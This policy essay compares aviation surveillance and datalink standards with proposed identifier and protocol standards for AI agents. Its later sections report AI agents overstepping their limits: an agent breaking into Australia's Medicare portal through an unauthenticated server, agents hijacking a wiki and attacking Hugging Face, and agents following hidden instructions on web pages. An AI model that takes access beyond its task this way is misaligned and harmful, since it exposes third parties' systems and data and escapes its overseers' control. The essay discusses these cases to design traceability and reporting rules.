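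Nepal had configured the system to accept positions with a containment radius of less than 0.6 nautical miles. According to ICAO's *A case study in Nepal*, Nepal's specialists could not match this setting to the parameters in an ICAO circular, so they lacked the confidence to go ahead. The stations were still in test operation in May 2024. The March 2026 meeting report gives the same status, although Nepal did not attend the meeting or send an update.

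Some of the guidance existed but was hard to find. At a 2024 workshop for the region's least developed countries, participants heard that several ICAO documents already contained the necessary information, and they asked ICAO to put the references in one place. ICAO is also preparing a manual to replace the outdated circular.

Laos had a wider set of problems. ICAO's *Case Study for ADS-B Implementation in Lao PDR* (2024) reports that two of the country's five stations had failed because of faulty GPS modules. Laos needed more trained technicians, had no tool for testing the stations, and had not settled how far apart controllers should keep aircraft when using ADS-B. ICAO had already sent specialists for several weeks at a time in 2022 and 2023. At the workshop, Laos asked for another team, and in 2025 it said the workshop had helped resolve some of the main issues.

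A country doesn't have to be rich to use ADS-B. Sri Lanka has five stations and has used ADS-B to separate aircraft between 29,000 and 46,000 feet since 2020. In early 2026 it was running trials at lower altitudes. The World Bank has classed Sri Lanka, Laos and Nepal as lower-middle-income countries in recent years, so income alone does not explain the difference between them. Trained staff and a decision about what quality to accept seem to matter more, though three countries are too few to be sure.

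A state can adopt a quality threshold that another state has already set. Thailand, whose seven stations went into full operation in September 2024, compared a year of reports with the American quality requirements and found that a small percentage did not meet them. A strict foreign threshold may exclude some usable reports, but a small authority could start with one that another regulator has already tested.

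### Sharing receivers with neighbors

A state can also use its neighbor's stations. Vietnam sends Singapore data from the island of Con Son, which helps Singapore's controllers follow aircraft over the South China Sea beyond radar range. Vietnam also installed a radio on the island so that these controllers can talk to the pilots. The two countries began ADS-B operations in December 2013 with aircraft 40 nautical miles apart. They reduced the spacing to 30 and then, in November 2016, to 20, so a route can now hold about twice as many aircraft at the same altitude.

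Few states have shared data so successfully. ICAO's regional table lists 25 data-sharing projects, of which nine are complete, one is in trials and fifteen are continuing. Five of the nine completed projects involve Singapore, and two more are between mainland China and Hong Kong. Several of the unfinished projects have waited years for government approval or a signature. India and Indonesia, for example, started theirs in 2018 and have agreed on a text but not signed it.

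Formats also cause problems, because aircraft all broadcast in the same way but ground stations forward the data in several versions of another format. Myanmar receives data from India but had not connected it to its controllers' main display because the network settings were incompatible. The same could happen with agents if all registries used the same credential format but each answered queries in its own way.

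### Reception from space

Since 2019, the American company Aireon has picked up ADS-B signals with receivers on Iridium's communications satellites. The receivers cover oceans, deserts and mountains where states could not build ground stations or afford to maintain them. Canada was the first customer and used the service over Hudson Bay and the North Atlantic, as FLYING's *Canada to Implement Space-Based ADS-B Mandate in 2023* describes.

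Papua New Guinea has adopted space-based ADS-B, and Malaysia was aiming to have it ready over the Bay of Bengal by the end of 2026. The Philippines and Thailand are studying it. India signed a contract with Aireon for the data in July 2019 but still had to decide how far to rely on it. At its last update to ICAO, India used the data only to give controllers a general picture of traffic.

Aireon's prices are mostly confidential. Air traffic control providers normally recover such costs by charging airlines to use their airspace. Laos, where most flights only pass overhead, could pass most of the bill to foreign airlines. A remote island with little traffic would have to spread a fixed fee over fewer flights. Aireon offers one basic service for free, the last known position of an aircraft in an emergency.

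A state without stations of its own also depends on one company. If the contract lapsed or the service failed, the state's controllers could lose their view of the traffic at once, and new ground stations would take years to build. A state's decision to buy the service also affects aircraft owners in other countries, who have to fit a suitable antenna. AOPA's *ADS-B with diversity required in Canada Class A* reports a coalition of aviation groups' objection that Canada's policy amounts to a new mandate for American operators, whose own country uses ground stations.

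Space-based data can weaken cooperation between neighbors. India stopped pursuing a data exchange with Sri Lanka once Aireon's satellite data met its needs. Sri Lanka is still willing to share, but would have to approach India again. Australia, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea are also reconsidering their plans to share ground stations.

### False positions and the cost of a backup

ADS-B messages carry no digital signature or other proof of who sent them. Someone with an inexpensive radio can broadcast any address and position, and a receiver cannot detect a false message from its contents alone. Singapore presented its measures against such spoofing at an ICAO symposium in April 2025.

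A signature would not solve ADS-B's other weakness, its reliance on satellite navigation. Jamming can leave an aircraft with no position to report. A false GPS signal can cause it to broadcast a wrong position, sometimes with indicators that rate its quality as good. Faulty equipment can have the same effect. ICAO's list of known problems includes Boeing 787s that sent wrong positions while reporting good quality.

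Interference has become much more common. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reported in June 2025 that GPS signal losses rose by 220 percent between 2021 and 2024. The causes can be mundane and hard to trace. When an airline kept losing GPS near certain taxiways at Auckland in the southern summer of 2025–26, investigators suspected a tracking device that a company had fitted to its airport vehicles. The problem eased when the company disconnected the device, but nobody has proved that it was the cause.

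Ground stations can check a position independently by comparing when a signal reached each of them. The differences show roughly where the transmitter was, and software can compare that location with the position in the message. This requires several stations with precisely synchronized clocks, so states with only one or two stations cannot do it. Aireon can make a similar check with satellites, and ICAO's *Review of Outcomes of SURICG9* notes this as one way to reduce the risk.

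Radar is the usual backup. New Zealand has relied mainly on ADS-B since the end of 2022, with 27 ground sites, but its rules require a backup that doesn't rely on satellite navigation on the main jet routes between Auckland, Wellington and Christchurch. It is installing three new radars to provide that backup. The Christchurch radar entered service in November 2025, and the other two were still being tested in March 2026. Three other radars are more than 30 years old, and spare parts for them are extremely difficult to buy.

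A radar site typically costs several million dollars, compared with a few hundred thousand for an ADS-B station. At those prices, New Zealand's three backup radars could cost about as much as its 27 ADS-B sites. Participants at the 2024 workshop advised against replacing all radar with ADS-B without a plan for interference or failed stations. For a poor state, keeping backup radar takes away much of the saving that made ADS-B attractive. Japanese grants paid for Nepal's present radars.

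### What agent identifiers could borrow

ICAO's address blocks would suit agents well. If each registry had its own range of numbers, Kenya and Portugal could issue identifiers without consulting each other. But the numbers would have to be much longer, because a company that started a thousand agents a minute would use up every 24-bit address in less than twelve days. An aircraft's address also changes when it moves to another country's register, which can break the link to the aircraft's history. An agent's identifier could instead be permanent, with a separate field for its current registry.

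Designers should build in verification from the first version, because adding it later is difficult. An ADS-B message on 1090 MHz holds 56 bits of content, while a common type of digital signature takes 512, so signing a single report would require at least ten more messages on a frequency that is already congested in places. Agents can send longer messages, so their cryptographic identifiers do not face this limit. But the seller would still need to check important facts with someone other than the agent, because a correctly signed order can contain a wrong spending limit, just as an aircraft can pass on a false GPS position. The seller might, for example, ask the buyer's payment provider to confirm the amount.

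Nepal's experience suggests that a standard should also include default settings. For example, it could set how old a credential check may be before a seller should repeat it, and let states choose a stricter limit. Otherwise each small registry would need a specialist to work out what to accept.

States could share a service for checking credentials, much as they share reception. To limit dependence, the price should be public and the contract should allow a second provider to take over. Basic checks could be free, with charges only for extra services.

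The service should collect faults automatically, because voluntary reporting may fail. ICAO's *Future of the Asia Pacific ADS-B Avionics Problem Reporting Database* (2026) counts only 15 reports from states since the database began, one of them after 2019. ICAO's regional group has agreed to close the database. The FAA keeps a list based on its own monitoring, which has proved more useful. It contains the addresses of aircraft that do not meet the minimum requirements, so that software can filter out their positions. An agent's owner would need a way to appeal such a listing.

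To test these ideas, a trial could recruit registries of different sizes, give half of them tested default settings and the other half only the text of the standard, and measure how long each took to go from installation to real purchases. If the defaults made little difference, a shortage of staff would be the more likely obstacle.

Researchers could also switch off the main checking service for a day without warning and count how many honest purchases failed in each country. If the service rejected all of 3,000 independent attempts to use revoked credentials, they could be about 95 percent confident that it accepts fewer than one in a thousand such attempts. They should also introduce a new version of the standard halfway through the trial and see which countries' agents stop working, because ADS-B's early adopters ran into trouble only when the requirements changed.

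## What happens when a message standard is required before the networks are ready?

Unlike an ADS-B broadcast, controller-pilot datalink is a two-way exchange of text messages, so it needs a working network. The European Commission made datalink compulsory in 2009, before Europe had a network that could carry the traffic. Six years later it had to postpone the deadline for aircraft from 2015 to 2020. A government that made an agent protocol such as A2A compulsory too early could face similar problems.

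### From log-on to reply

An airline declares an aircraft's datalink equipment in the flight plan. A typical exchange then goes as follows:

1. The crew log on by entering a code for the control center, such as KUSA for the United States. AIN's *Eurocontrol Issues CPDLC Datalink Guidelines for Aircraft Operators* (2026) reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management agency, wants crews to do this ten minutes before they enter airspace where datalink is compulsory.
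2. The center's computer matches the log-on with the flight plan and opens a connection. An outdated flight plan or a callsign in the wrong format can prevent this.
3. The controller sends a message from a standard set, such as "PROCEED DIRECT TO" followed by the name of a waypoint.
4. The pilot reads the message, loads the new route into the flight computer, checks it and answers WILCO (will comply), UNABLE or STANDBY. After STANDBY, the pilot still has to accept or refuse.
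5. As the aircraft nears the edge of the center's airspace, the center passes the log-on details to the next one, which takes over the connection.

Datalink frees radio time but is slow. At Maastricht, a center in the Netherlands that controls high-altitude traffic, a third of all radio calls were only hellos or goodbyes as aircraft moved between controllers, and datalink could replace those. In an early live trial there, a datalink exchange took 49 seconds on average, FlightGlobal reported. Controllers still use voice for anything urgent.

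An unanswered message can be dangerous. L3Harris, the contractor for the American datalink service, warns in its *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026) about a display on some Airbus aircraft. If a pilot requests a route change and gets no reply for seven and a half minutes, the screen alternates between "REMINDER" and "NO ATC REPLY". Some pilots mistook this for approval and changed course without a clearance. Pilots also leave controllers' messages unanswered, and missing replies to certain messages account for about a quarter of the problems with American datalink.

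### Two families of messages

Airlines and control centers use two incompatible families of datalink messages. One, FANS 1/A, grew out of ACARS, which airlines used to exchange operational messages with their aircraft. Wandels (2005) notes that European controllers also used ACARS at first, but only for exchanges that were not time-critical, such as departure clearances.

FANS suits oceans, where aircraft are beyond the range of radar and ordinary radio but can send messages by satellite. In a paper for a 2003 conference, ICAO described how FANS let controllers reduce the distance between aircraft on some routes to as little as 30 nautical miles, so that more of them could fly at their most economical altitude. Crews could also get a better route in flight.

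Europe chose ATN B1, the first version of a message set for ICAO's Aeronautical Telecommunication Network. Its designers intended it for crowded continental airspace, and it runs over VDL Mode 2, a digital radio link to ground stations.

For a while the United States seemed likely to go the same way. Kelly, writing in FlightGlobal in the early 2000s, called the European plan compatible with the American one. But the American program had stalled by 2004, when Aviation Today published *Link 2000 CPDLC System Steams Ahead*, and the United States later built its domestic service on FANS. According to Aviation Week's *Checklist*, both services now use VDL Mode 2 radios over land but different messages. An aircraft with a suitable radio can therefore still be unable to exchange messages with a European controller.

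Some aircraft carry both systems, and ground computers usually handle the switch between them as a flight arrives from the Atlantic. Shieff (2026), in *CPDLC in Europe*, reports that this switch still causes many complaints from pilots. Some crews log off manually near the boundary, which can interrupt an automatic handover that was working.

### Europe's rule and the dropped connections

*Commission Regulation (EC) No 29/2009* (2009) required datalink on flights above 28,500 feet so that controllers could handle more flights, because voice channels were filling up. The European Commission estimated that at least 75 percent of flights needed datalink for a sufficient gain. Aircraft with a first airworthiness certificate from 2011 or later had to have it, and older ones had until 5 February 2015. Aircraft certified before 2014 that already had FANS, another datalink system, were exempt because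 the Commission saw no economic case for making their owners install a second one.

The Commission described ATN over VDL Mode 2 as "the only validated solution for harmonised deployment". Yet Maastricht had already reported an abnormal number of disconnections in 2008, according to AIN's *Europe Postpones Controller-Pilot Datalink Mandate* (2015). Engineers call these provider aborts because the network, rather than the crew or the controller, ends the connection.

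Other centers and airlines had the same problem. In December 2013 the Commission asked EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, to investigate. EASA reported in April 2014 that it could not trace the aborts to one predictable cause. It blamed a combination of radio conditions and running the whole service on a single frequency, and concluded that the service needed several frequencies to perform acceptably.

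Aborts added to the workload that datalink was meant to reduce. EASA advised crews to return to voice after an abort and reconnect only at the next planned connection, which often meant the next flight.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/310* (2015) moved the deadline to 5 February 2018 for ground systems and 5 February 2020 for aircraft. The Commission set the dates two years apart because it wanted a working ground network before airlines had to use it. Some member states thought five years was too long and feared a loss of momentum, but their representatives voted for the change.

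### How often connections failed, and why

The specification allowed at most one provider abort per 100 hours of datalink use. The table shows how far the service was from that target.

| Measurement | Aborts per 100 hours |
|---|---|
| Target | 1 or fewer |
| Maastricht, peak in 2014 | 24 |
| ELSA study, average | 20 |
| ELSA study, best avionics | Under 4 |
| Eurocontrol, late 2017 | Just under 5 |
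| Maastricht, lowest in 2018 | 1 |

The Maastricht figures come from Aviation News Online's *SITAONAIR exceeds Single European Sky targets with datalink upgrade*, which prints them as percentages, although they appear to be aborts per 100 hours. SITAONAIR sold the network service, so it had an interest in showing a large improvement.

If aborts happened at random, a flight connected for two hours would have had about a 33 percent chance of at least one abort at the ELSA average rate, compared with 2 percent at the target rate. A center with 50 connected aircraft would have averaged ten aborts an hour, compared with one every two hours at the target rate.

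The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's partnership for air traffic research, commissioned a research project called ELSA. *New Study Recommends Path Forward for CPDLC in Europe* (Bellamy, 2016) reports that the researchers analyzed more than 400 flights and 3 million exchanges between air and ground, ran simulations equivalent to 350,000 flight hours, and stress-tested common types of avionics.

The researchers found that aircraft switched between ground stations far more often in areas with poor coverage and in areas with many stations and heavy traffic. Avionics from different manufacturers also differed in how well they stayed connected. The researchers traced this to standards that manufacturers could implement in different ways, so two compliant products could perform very differently.

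Congestion made the problem worse. In a separate capacity study, the SESAR Joint Undertaking concluded in 2015 that the single frequency had already reached its limit and that busy areas needed at least four frequencies. Controllers shared the link with airlines, which used it for their own operational messages. Eurocontrol feared that new aircraft such as the A320neo would soon send much more data, according to Aviation Today's *Eurocontrol Network Manager Now Monitoring Datalink Performance* (2017). In its first performance reports, Eurocontrol found that the infrastructure needed "major enhancement".

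The early Maastricht trial could hardly have revealed this, because its 10,000 flights involved only 11 airlines and seven types of aircraft. By 2016, more than 4,500 aircraft were connecting to the European network, though very few of them used datalink to communicate with controllers.

Adding frequencies helped quickly. The SESAR Deployment Manager, which coordinated the repair, reports in *Data Link Services* that the abort rate fell by about 67 percent between July and November 2017, even as slightly more aircraft used the service. It also says that the earlier rollout had been fragmented and unsynchronized, so better coordination may have contributed to the drop.

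### Lists of avionics that may connect

While the repair was under way, some centers turned away aircraft whose equipment caused trouble. According to Honeywell's *CPDLC Issues in Europe* (2020), Maastricht and the Swiss, Portuguese and French providers allowed connections only from avionics with an acceptable abort rate and kept a list of versions that could not connect. IFALPA (2017), the international pilots' federation, published an explanation that faulty or outdated avionics had caused most of the aborts at Maastricht and Skyguide, the Swiss provider.

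The lists protected everyone else's datalink connections, but an aircraft could now comply with the law and still be refused one. OpsGroup's *Datalink in Europe* notes that controllers still allowed these aircraft to fly above 28,500 feet. Their owners had paid for datalink, but their crews continued to communicate by voice radio.

The researchers called the better equipment "best in class", a term that EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0524* describes as controversial. The document proposes tying approval to specific standards instead. It also says that some avionics displayed the instruction to turn a number of degrees left or right differently from ICAO's standard wording, so a pilot could receive the message intact and turn the wrong amount.

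Laboratory tests miss some of these faults. The US FAA tests an aircraft's flight management computer before it allows a new configuration to use datalink en route, but these tests cannot check the communications unit or the radio. The FAA therefore gives the configuration a "yellow" rating when admitting it, monitors its performance, and can later change the rating to green or red. Avionics that are rated red or are not on the FAA's list cannot use datalink en route.

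Several waypoints can have the same name, and L3Harris reports that some flight computers have loaded the wrong one after receiving a correct message. A network test would not catch this fault. L3Harris tells crews to check that the waypoint is the one already on their route.

European regulators also required a message that, according to a survey, no European provider used. Under the original standard, pilots who switched to a new radio frequency could send the message to confirm that they were monitoring it. EASA's *Opinion No 06/2019* (2019) explains that the message did not prove the pilot was listening, and that pilots could mistype the frequency or forget to send the message. Newer aircraft that could not send it would still have broken the rule, so EASA proposed changing the rule to accommodate them.

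### Why it paid to equip last

Airlines that installed datalink early got little for their money. By 2016 about 40 percent of daily flights in Europe had the equipment, but about 60 percent of the aircraft with avionics from the three main suppliers needed upgrades. EASA's *SIB 2019-13* (2019) reminded operators that their installations also had to work on several frequencies. An airline that waited could buy equipment with the known faults corrected.

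A small example shows how strong this incentive can be. Ten airlines of equal size must install datalink within five years. The equipment costs the same whenever they buy it, but an airline that buys early has a 50 percent chance of needing a €40,000 upgrade per aircraft, so buying early costs an extra €20,000 per aircraft on average. Delays fall if at least 75 percent of flights have datalink before the deadline, which requires eight airlines to buy early. All ten airlines then save €30,000 per aircraft, including those that waited.

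| Other airlines that equip early | Result of equipping early | Result of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | −€20,000 | €0 |
| Exactly 7 | +€10,000 | €0 |
| 8 or 9 | +€10,000 | +€30,000 |

If all ten airlines equip early, each gains €10,000 per aircraft. But an individual airline gains by equipping early only if exactly seven others do so, and it cannot know that in advance. If there is also a 50 percent chance that the ground network will not work in time, the expected saving falls to €15,000. This is less than the expected cost of the upgrade, and every airline does better by waiting, whatever the others do.

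A subsidy that covered the upgrade would remove the advantage of waiting. So would a benefit reserved for equipped aircraft, if it was worth more than €20,000 and did not depend on how many other aircraft were equipped. The real sums varied by aircraft, and some early buyers had other uses for the equipment, but the incentives favored waiting.

European rules offered some compensation for equipping aircraft early. In the 2015 amendment, the Commission pointed out that authorities could already take early adoption into account when they set navigation charges or allocated departure slots. In 2004, according to Aviation Today, 25 aircraft had datalink and the program had funds to equip another 124. This funding was enough for a trial but far too little to offset the risk for thousands of aircraft.

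### Europe's service since 2020

The aircraft requirement took effect on 5 February 2020, with more exemptions than in 2009. EASA's *Entry into force of Airspace Requirement on Data Link Operations* lists the exempt aircraft as those first certified before 1995, those certified before 2018 that already had FANS, and most smaller business aircraft certified before the deadline. OpsGroup's *Your aircraft may now be exempt from Europe's 2020 datalink mandate* quotes the explanation that such operators account for far fewer flights and that regulators did not want to put an undue economic burden on them.

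The FANS exemption is a declared exception that freed aircraft owners from the duty to install a second system and saved airlines the cost, but it did not connect the two families. OpsGroup notes that an aircraft with only FANS cannot use datalink across most of Europe. Controllers there have to use voice with these aircraft instead.

Carey's *Data-Link Mandates Come Due* cites a SESAR Deployment Manager estimate that 66 percent of aircraft in Europe would have ATN B1 in 2020. The Commission's 75 percent referred to flights, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Europe seems likely to have fallen short.

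The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1770* (2023) repealed the 2009 regulation that introduced the datalink requirement but kept the requirement itself. It also exempts many older models, including the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A340. The share of equipped aircraft should rise as airlines retire these models.

The network works much better now. SITA's *Summer 2025* (2025) reports no outages on its network that year and more than 22,000 flights using datalink on peak days, around 60 percent of commercial traffic. SITA had added another frequency across large parts of Europe. SITA sells the service, and its report gives no abort rate to compare with the old target, but the growth in use suggests that controllers and pilots trust datalink more than before.

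That trust has made failures more disruptive. A service interruption in 2024, which SITA attributes to an external problem, weakened confidence across Europe. SITA says in *VDL works. Now we need to act on that evidence* (2026) that several datalink outages in Central Europe in summer 2025, unrelated to its radio link, forced controllers to reroute around 20 percent of traffic in the peak months. Controllers could go back to voice when few aircraft used datalink, but they now handle more flights than they could manage by voice alone.

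### Smaller steps over the Atlantic and in the United States

States around the North Atlantic introduced their datalink requirement in stages, adding airspace each time. According to the American business aviation association (NBAA, 2015), from February 2013 aircraft needed FANS only on two of the tracks laid out across the ocean, between 36,000 and 39,000 feet. In February 2015 the requirement spread to all the tracks, from 35,000 feet. The plan extended it to the whole region at those altitudes in December 2017 and to everything from 29,000 feet upward in January 2020. The last stage took effect on the date announced five years earlier, though Carey gives an upper limit of 41,000 feet.

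In the early stages, an airline without FANS could still cross the Atlantic on another track or at a less economical altitude. It therefore had its own reason to buy the equipment, unlike the airlines in the payoff example. The planners also exempted areas that needed datalink less, such as those with radar or similar surveillance. They aimed for FANS on 90 percent of flights above 29,000 feet by 2018 and 95 percent by 2020.

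The North Atlantic had an easier task than Europe because many long-haul aircraft already had FANS and traffic over the ocean is much lighter than over Frankfurt. The stages may have helped, but the North Atlantic would probably have had fewer problems than Europe even without them.

The United States has never required domestic datalink. It started with departure clearances at airports, where a pilot who loses the connection is still on the ground. The FAA also helped airlines pay for early equipment. According to FLYING's *FAA's Data Comm Tower Service Now Available at 62 U.S. Airports*, about 6,000 aircraft use the airport service, well above the original goal. The subsidy was only part of the reason, since airlines also saved time on the taxiway.

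En route datalink came later. AIN's *FAA Opens CPDLC Datalink Services to All Equipped Operators in U.S* (2023) reports that only trial participants could use it until November 2023, when the FAA opened it to all suitably equipped aircraft. Business aviation has adopted it eagerly. NBAA (2025) counted 3,689 general aviation aircraft that had used it within three months, slightly more than the 3,473 from the main airlines, although the airlines fly more often.

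The FAA is also adding messages in stages. Centers begin with a basic set of messages, and those that have upgraded can also send instructions for holding patterns or for detours around storms. So a problem with a new message affects only the centers that have introduced it.

Even this cautious rollout is unfinished. In June 2026 the New York and Washington centers had temporarily stopped both sending datalink messages to aircraft en route and accepting route requests. The July edition of the FAA's *En-Route CPDLC Participation List* (2026) has 41 pages of aircraft and avionics combinations, with the known faults and the upgrade that would fix each one. But no airline broke a law while waiting for a repair, and the FAA didn't have to postpone a legal deadline.

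### Latin America and the Caribbean

Some states have had no datalink service for aircraft to connect to. *Exploring Datalink in Latin America and Caribbean* (2022) describes how CANSO, the international association of air traffic control providers, plans to help members in the region that have yet to introduce it. The plan includes webinars and short reference guides on how to prepare, how to stay compatible with neighbors and what other providers have learned. CANSO also wants to reduce failures when flights pass between centers that use different datalink systems, FANS and ATN.

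These providers could benefit from adopting datalink last. They can buy ground systems that others have already debugged, and most long-haul aircraft overhead already have datalink. Using FANS over satellite would also save them from building a chain of radio stations across mountains and rainforest. Complete VDL Mode 2 coverage is hard to achieve even for a rich country, and the FAA does not guarantee it below 16,000 feet.

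Even with webinars, a provider still has to pay for a compatible control system, a contract with a network company, and technicians who can tell whether a dropped connection was caused by the aircraft, the network or the provider's own software. European specialists with far more money took years to work out what was causing dropped connections. If states in the region had faced a deadline like Europe's, airlines would have paid for equipment they could not use there, and the states could have done little except declare an exception.

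### Introducing an agent protocol in stages

A government that wants to require an agent protocol could start with a trial that measures failures under a realistic load. Kenya's registry might handle agents from ten companies but collapse when a popular concert goes on sale and a million agents request credential checks. The trial should include sudden peaks in traffic, old software and slow connections.

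The deadline for companies could then depend on how reliably the registries work. Europe's revised rule set the aircraft deadline two years after the one for ground systems, but it would have applied even if the ground systems still didn't work. A law on agents could begin the compliance period for companies only after the registries had stayed within a published failure limit for six months. States whose registries exceeded the limit could keep using a simpler check, so that one weak network would not delay everyone.

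The first stage should be useful to a company even if few others take part, as FANS was on the best Atlantic tracks. Sellers might begin by giving agents with verifiable credentials a higher purchase limit. Credentials could then become compulsory for expensive orders, and for all orders only once the system had been shown to work. Small developers would be less inclined to delay adopting the protocol if a public fund paid for the changes that a new version required.

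Translation needs its own tests, whether it happens in a gateway between national systems or inside an agent that supports two protocols. These tests must check more than message format, because "reserve" might hold a seat for free in one protocol and commit the buyer to pay in another. Even a correct message could lead an agent to buy a ticket for a concert of the same name in another city, much as the flight computers picked the wrong waypoint.

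Perhaps none of this carries over, because updating software is much cheaper than replacing a radio in an aircraft. Researchers could find out by comparing companies that adopted A2A before version 1.0 with similar companies that waited. They would add up the hours each company spent building and repairing its connection, and weigh them against its extra sales. If the early adopters did better, governments would not need to subsidize them.

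Researchers could also test whether long live trials are needed. They could use a trial with a hundred agents to predict the failure rate with ten thousand, then with a million, and measure the error in each prediction. If the predictions were accurate, governments could safely move faster than the FAA did. To test translation between protocols, researchers could send the same thousand orders directly and through a gateway, then count how often the buyer ended up with a different ticket, price or obligation. If that almost never happened, two families of agent protocols could coexist with little trouble, and states would have less reason to require everyone to use the same one.

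## How far does the comparison with aircraft hold for AI agents?

AI agents only partly share the features of aircraft that aviation standards rely on. Aircraft are expensive and slow to change. An airline may need years to refit its fleet, while a company can update its agents overnight. Each aircraft is also registered in one state and can be seen crossing borders. A few manufacturers build most airliners, and nearly everyone in the industry wants to avoid a crash.

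### A register for something that can be copied

An aircraft's tail number can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. An agent's identifier could similarly link to past incidents or to a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. But *IDs for AI Systems* would identify chat sessions, or instances, which are much less stable than aircraft because a user creates a new one just by regenerating an answer. The paper suggests an identifier with one part for the system and another for the instance, much like the code that Liu and colleagues proposed in China.

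Agents can also start other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent creates several more through different companies and has them all make scam calls. If each new agent's ID links back to the agent that started it, police can follow the links to the user. But if the companies are in different countries and one of those countries doesn't require the links, police may be unable to trace the calls to the user.

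Copying also makes misused IDs harder to detect. An aircraft can be in only one place at a time, so the same address appearing over two continents reveals a mistake or a fraud. But a thousand copies of an agent can legitimately appear in fifty countries in the same minute, so an agent using a stolen ID would not stand out among them.

People can also run agents on their own computers, with no deployer to register. *IDs for AI Systems* leaves the details of this case to later work but suggests an automated service modeled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates. With such a service, a developer in Nairobi might not have to rent an agent from a large company, but the service would not necessarily establish who is responsible for the agent the developer runs.

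Later proposals differ on whether to register agents. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record names the model, its version and a linked human operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance. An investigator places distinctive wording, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the vendor searches its own records for the session that contains it. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to evade them, and a version based on meaning still worked when attackers paraphrased the text. This method would suit a state that cannot afford a registry, but it depends on the vendor keeping records and agreeing to search them.

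### No visible border crossing

Airlines file flight plans, so controllers expect each aircraft at the border. An agent's request looks much like any other web traffic, and the server that receives it may be in a third country. The nearest equivalent to a border post is the "agent channel" that Chan and colleagues discuss, which would separate agents' traffic from everyone else's. Websites could then require an ID for everything that arrives through it. But an agent that posed as a human would avoid the channel, and tests for telling humans from software have become less reliable.

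States can still place checks where an agent does something consequential. *IDs for AI Systems* favors requiring IDs for large financial transactions and for services that let agents contact people, such as telephone networks. It recommends limited experiments and would not shut out agents without IDs altogether. A bank could accept small payments from unidentified agents but refuse large ones. This is more like a customs check than air traffic control, because the bank sees only the payment and not what else the agent does.

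### Fast updates and many builders

Deployers can update agents faster than airlines can re-equip aircraft, which is mostly an advantage. When a protocol changes, a deployer can update its software once for all its customers, so upgrades should seldom delay agent standards. However, copies that people have downloaded may never be updated.

Frequent updates make old information about an AI system unreliable. According to *IDs for AI Systems*, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original system card. The paper proposes giving a system a new identifier whenever its underlying model is changed or fine-tuned (trained further on other data). A seller could then see that a certificate belonged to an earlier version. A small testing body would have to choose between testing every version and letting its certificates lapse.

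The number of manufacturers depends on what counts as the product. Few companies can train the most capable models, so negotiators can reach most of them easily, but many more companies turn those models into agents. One deployer may supply a system to another, which modifies it and sells it to the public. An airline cannot redesign an aircraft's wing without a regulator's approval, but a deployer can change an agent's instructions, tools and memory in an afternoon.

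### Accidents that nobody sees

Aircraft crashes are public, and they kill people the airline has an interest in protecting. Under the Chicago Convention, the state where a serious accident happens investigates it and must let the state of registry send observers. This works because the state where an aircraft crashes will almost certainly know about it.

When an agent causes harm, the victim may not notice, and the company may prefer not to disclose it. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

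Other organizations have been quicker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered on 28 July 2026 that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organizations, and it published a statement a week later. AI companies have some interest in openness, because customers and governments may punish them if an incident comes out another way. Aviation's safety rules mostly assume that operators want to land safely, but a ticket tout has no such interest in openness or safety, since its agents cause harm when they work as intended.

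### What earlier notice would have changed in Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found that the Medicare portal's server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or kept its access.

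The Australian government learned of this in September. The delay had three parts, each with a different remedy.

| Stage | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 | An agent identifier in the server's logs |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 | A deadline for notifying foreign victims |
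| From the email until the prime minister's office and national cyber officials heard | 9 | A known contact point with staff on duty |

After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed earlier activity across billions of training and evaluation runs and found the breach. If the agents had carried identifiers, OpenAI could have published the relevant ones in July and asked website operators around the world to search their logs for them. The Australian agency might then have found the breach weeks earlier.

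This would have worked only if the standard covered agents that companies use internally. The Medicare agent was not a public product and lacked the usual safeguards. An agent that breaks into a server might also leave out its identifier, so the company's network should attach one to all traffic it sends to the open internet. Even then, investigators would need other evidence, because a criminal could copy an identifier to frame someone else.

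A duty to give notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the warning forward to 15 August, 26 days before the email. The flaw might then have been repaired sooner. Australian staff began work on it only in mid-September, and until then anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). A standard could allow for this with a short warning first and a full report later.

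The last nine days had little to do with OpenAI. Its email went to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day, although the same agency had a security center that worked around the clock. Australia had the people and the equipment, but the message did not reach them. Even a small state could avoid this mistake with a single contact point that someone checks at night.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), faults both the timing and the method of disclosure and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. The government now plans a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament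 means for your business* reports that OpenAI has apologized and told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that it would report incidents immediately. A poorer country might struggle to get a senior executive to a hearing, so it would gain more than Australia from an international duty to report incidents.

### Why passing a test shows less about an agent

A technician can test a transponder by measuring its signal. The standard lists the messages a transponder may send, and a unit that passes will keep sending the same messages unless it breaks or someone alters it.

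An agent's behavior depends on its model, instructions and tools, and on what it reads during a task. It might ask for approval in a hundred test purchases and then fail to ask on a website that contains hidden instructions, and testers cannot list every page it will read.

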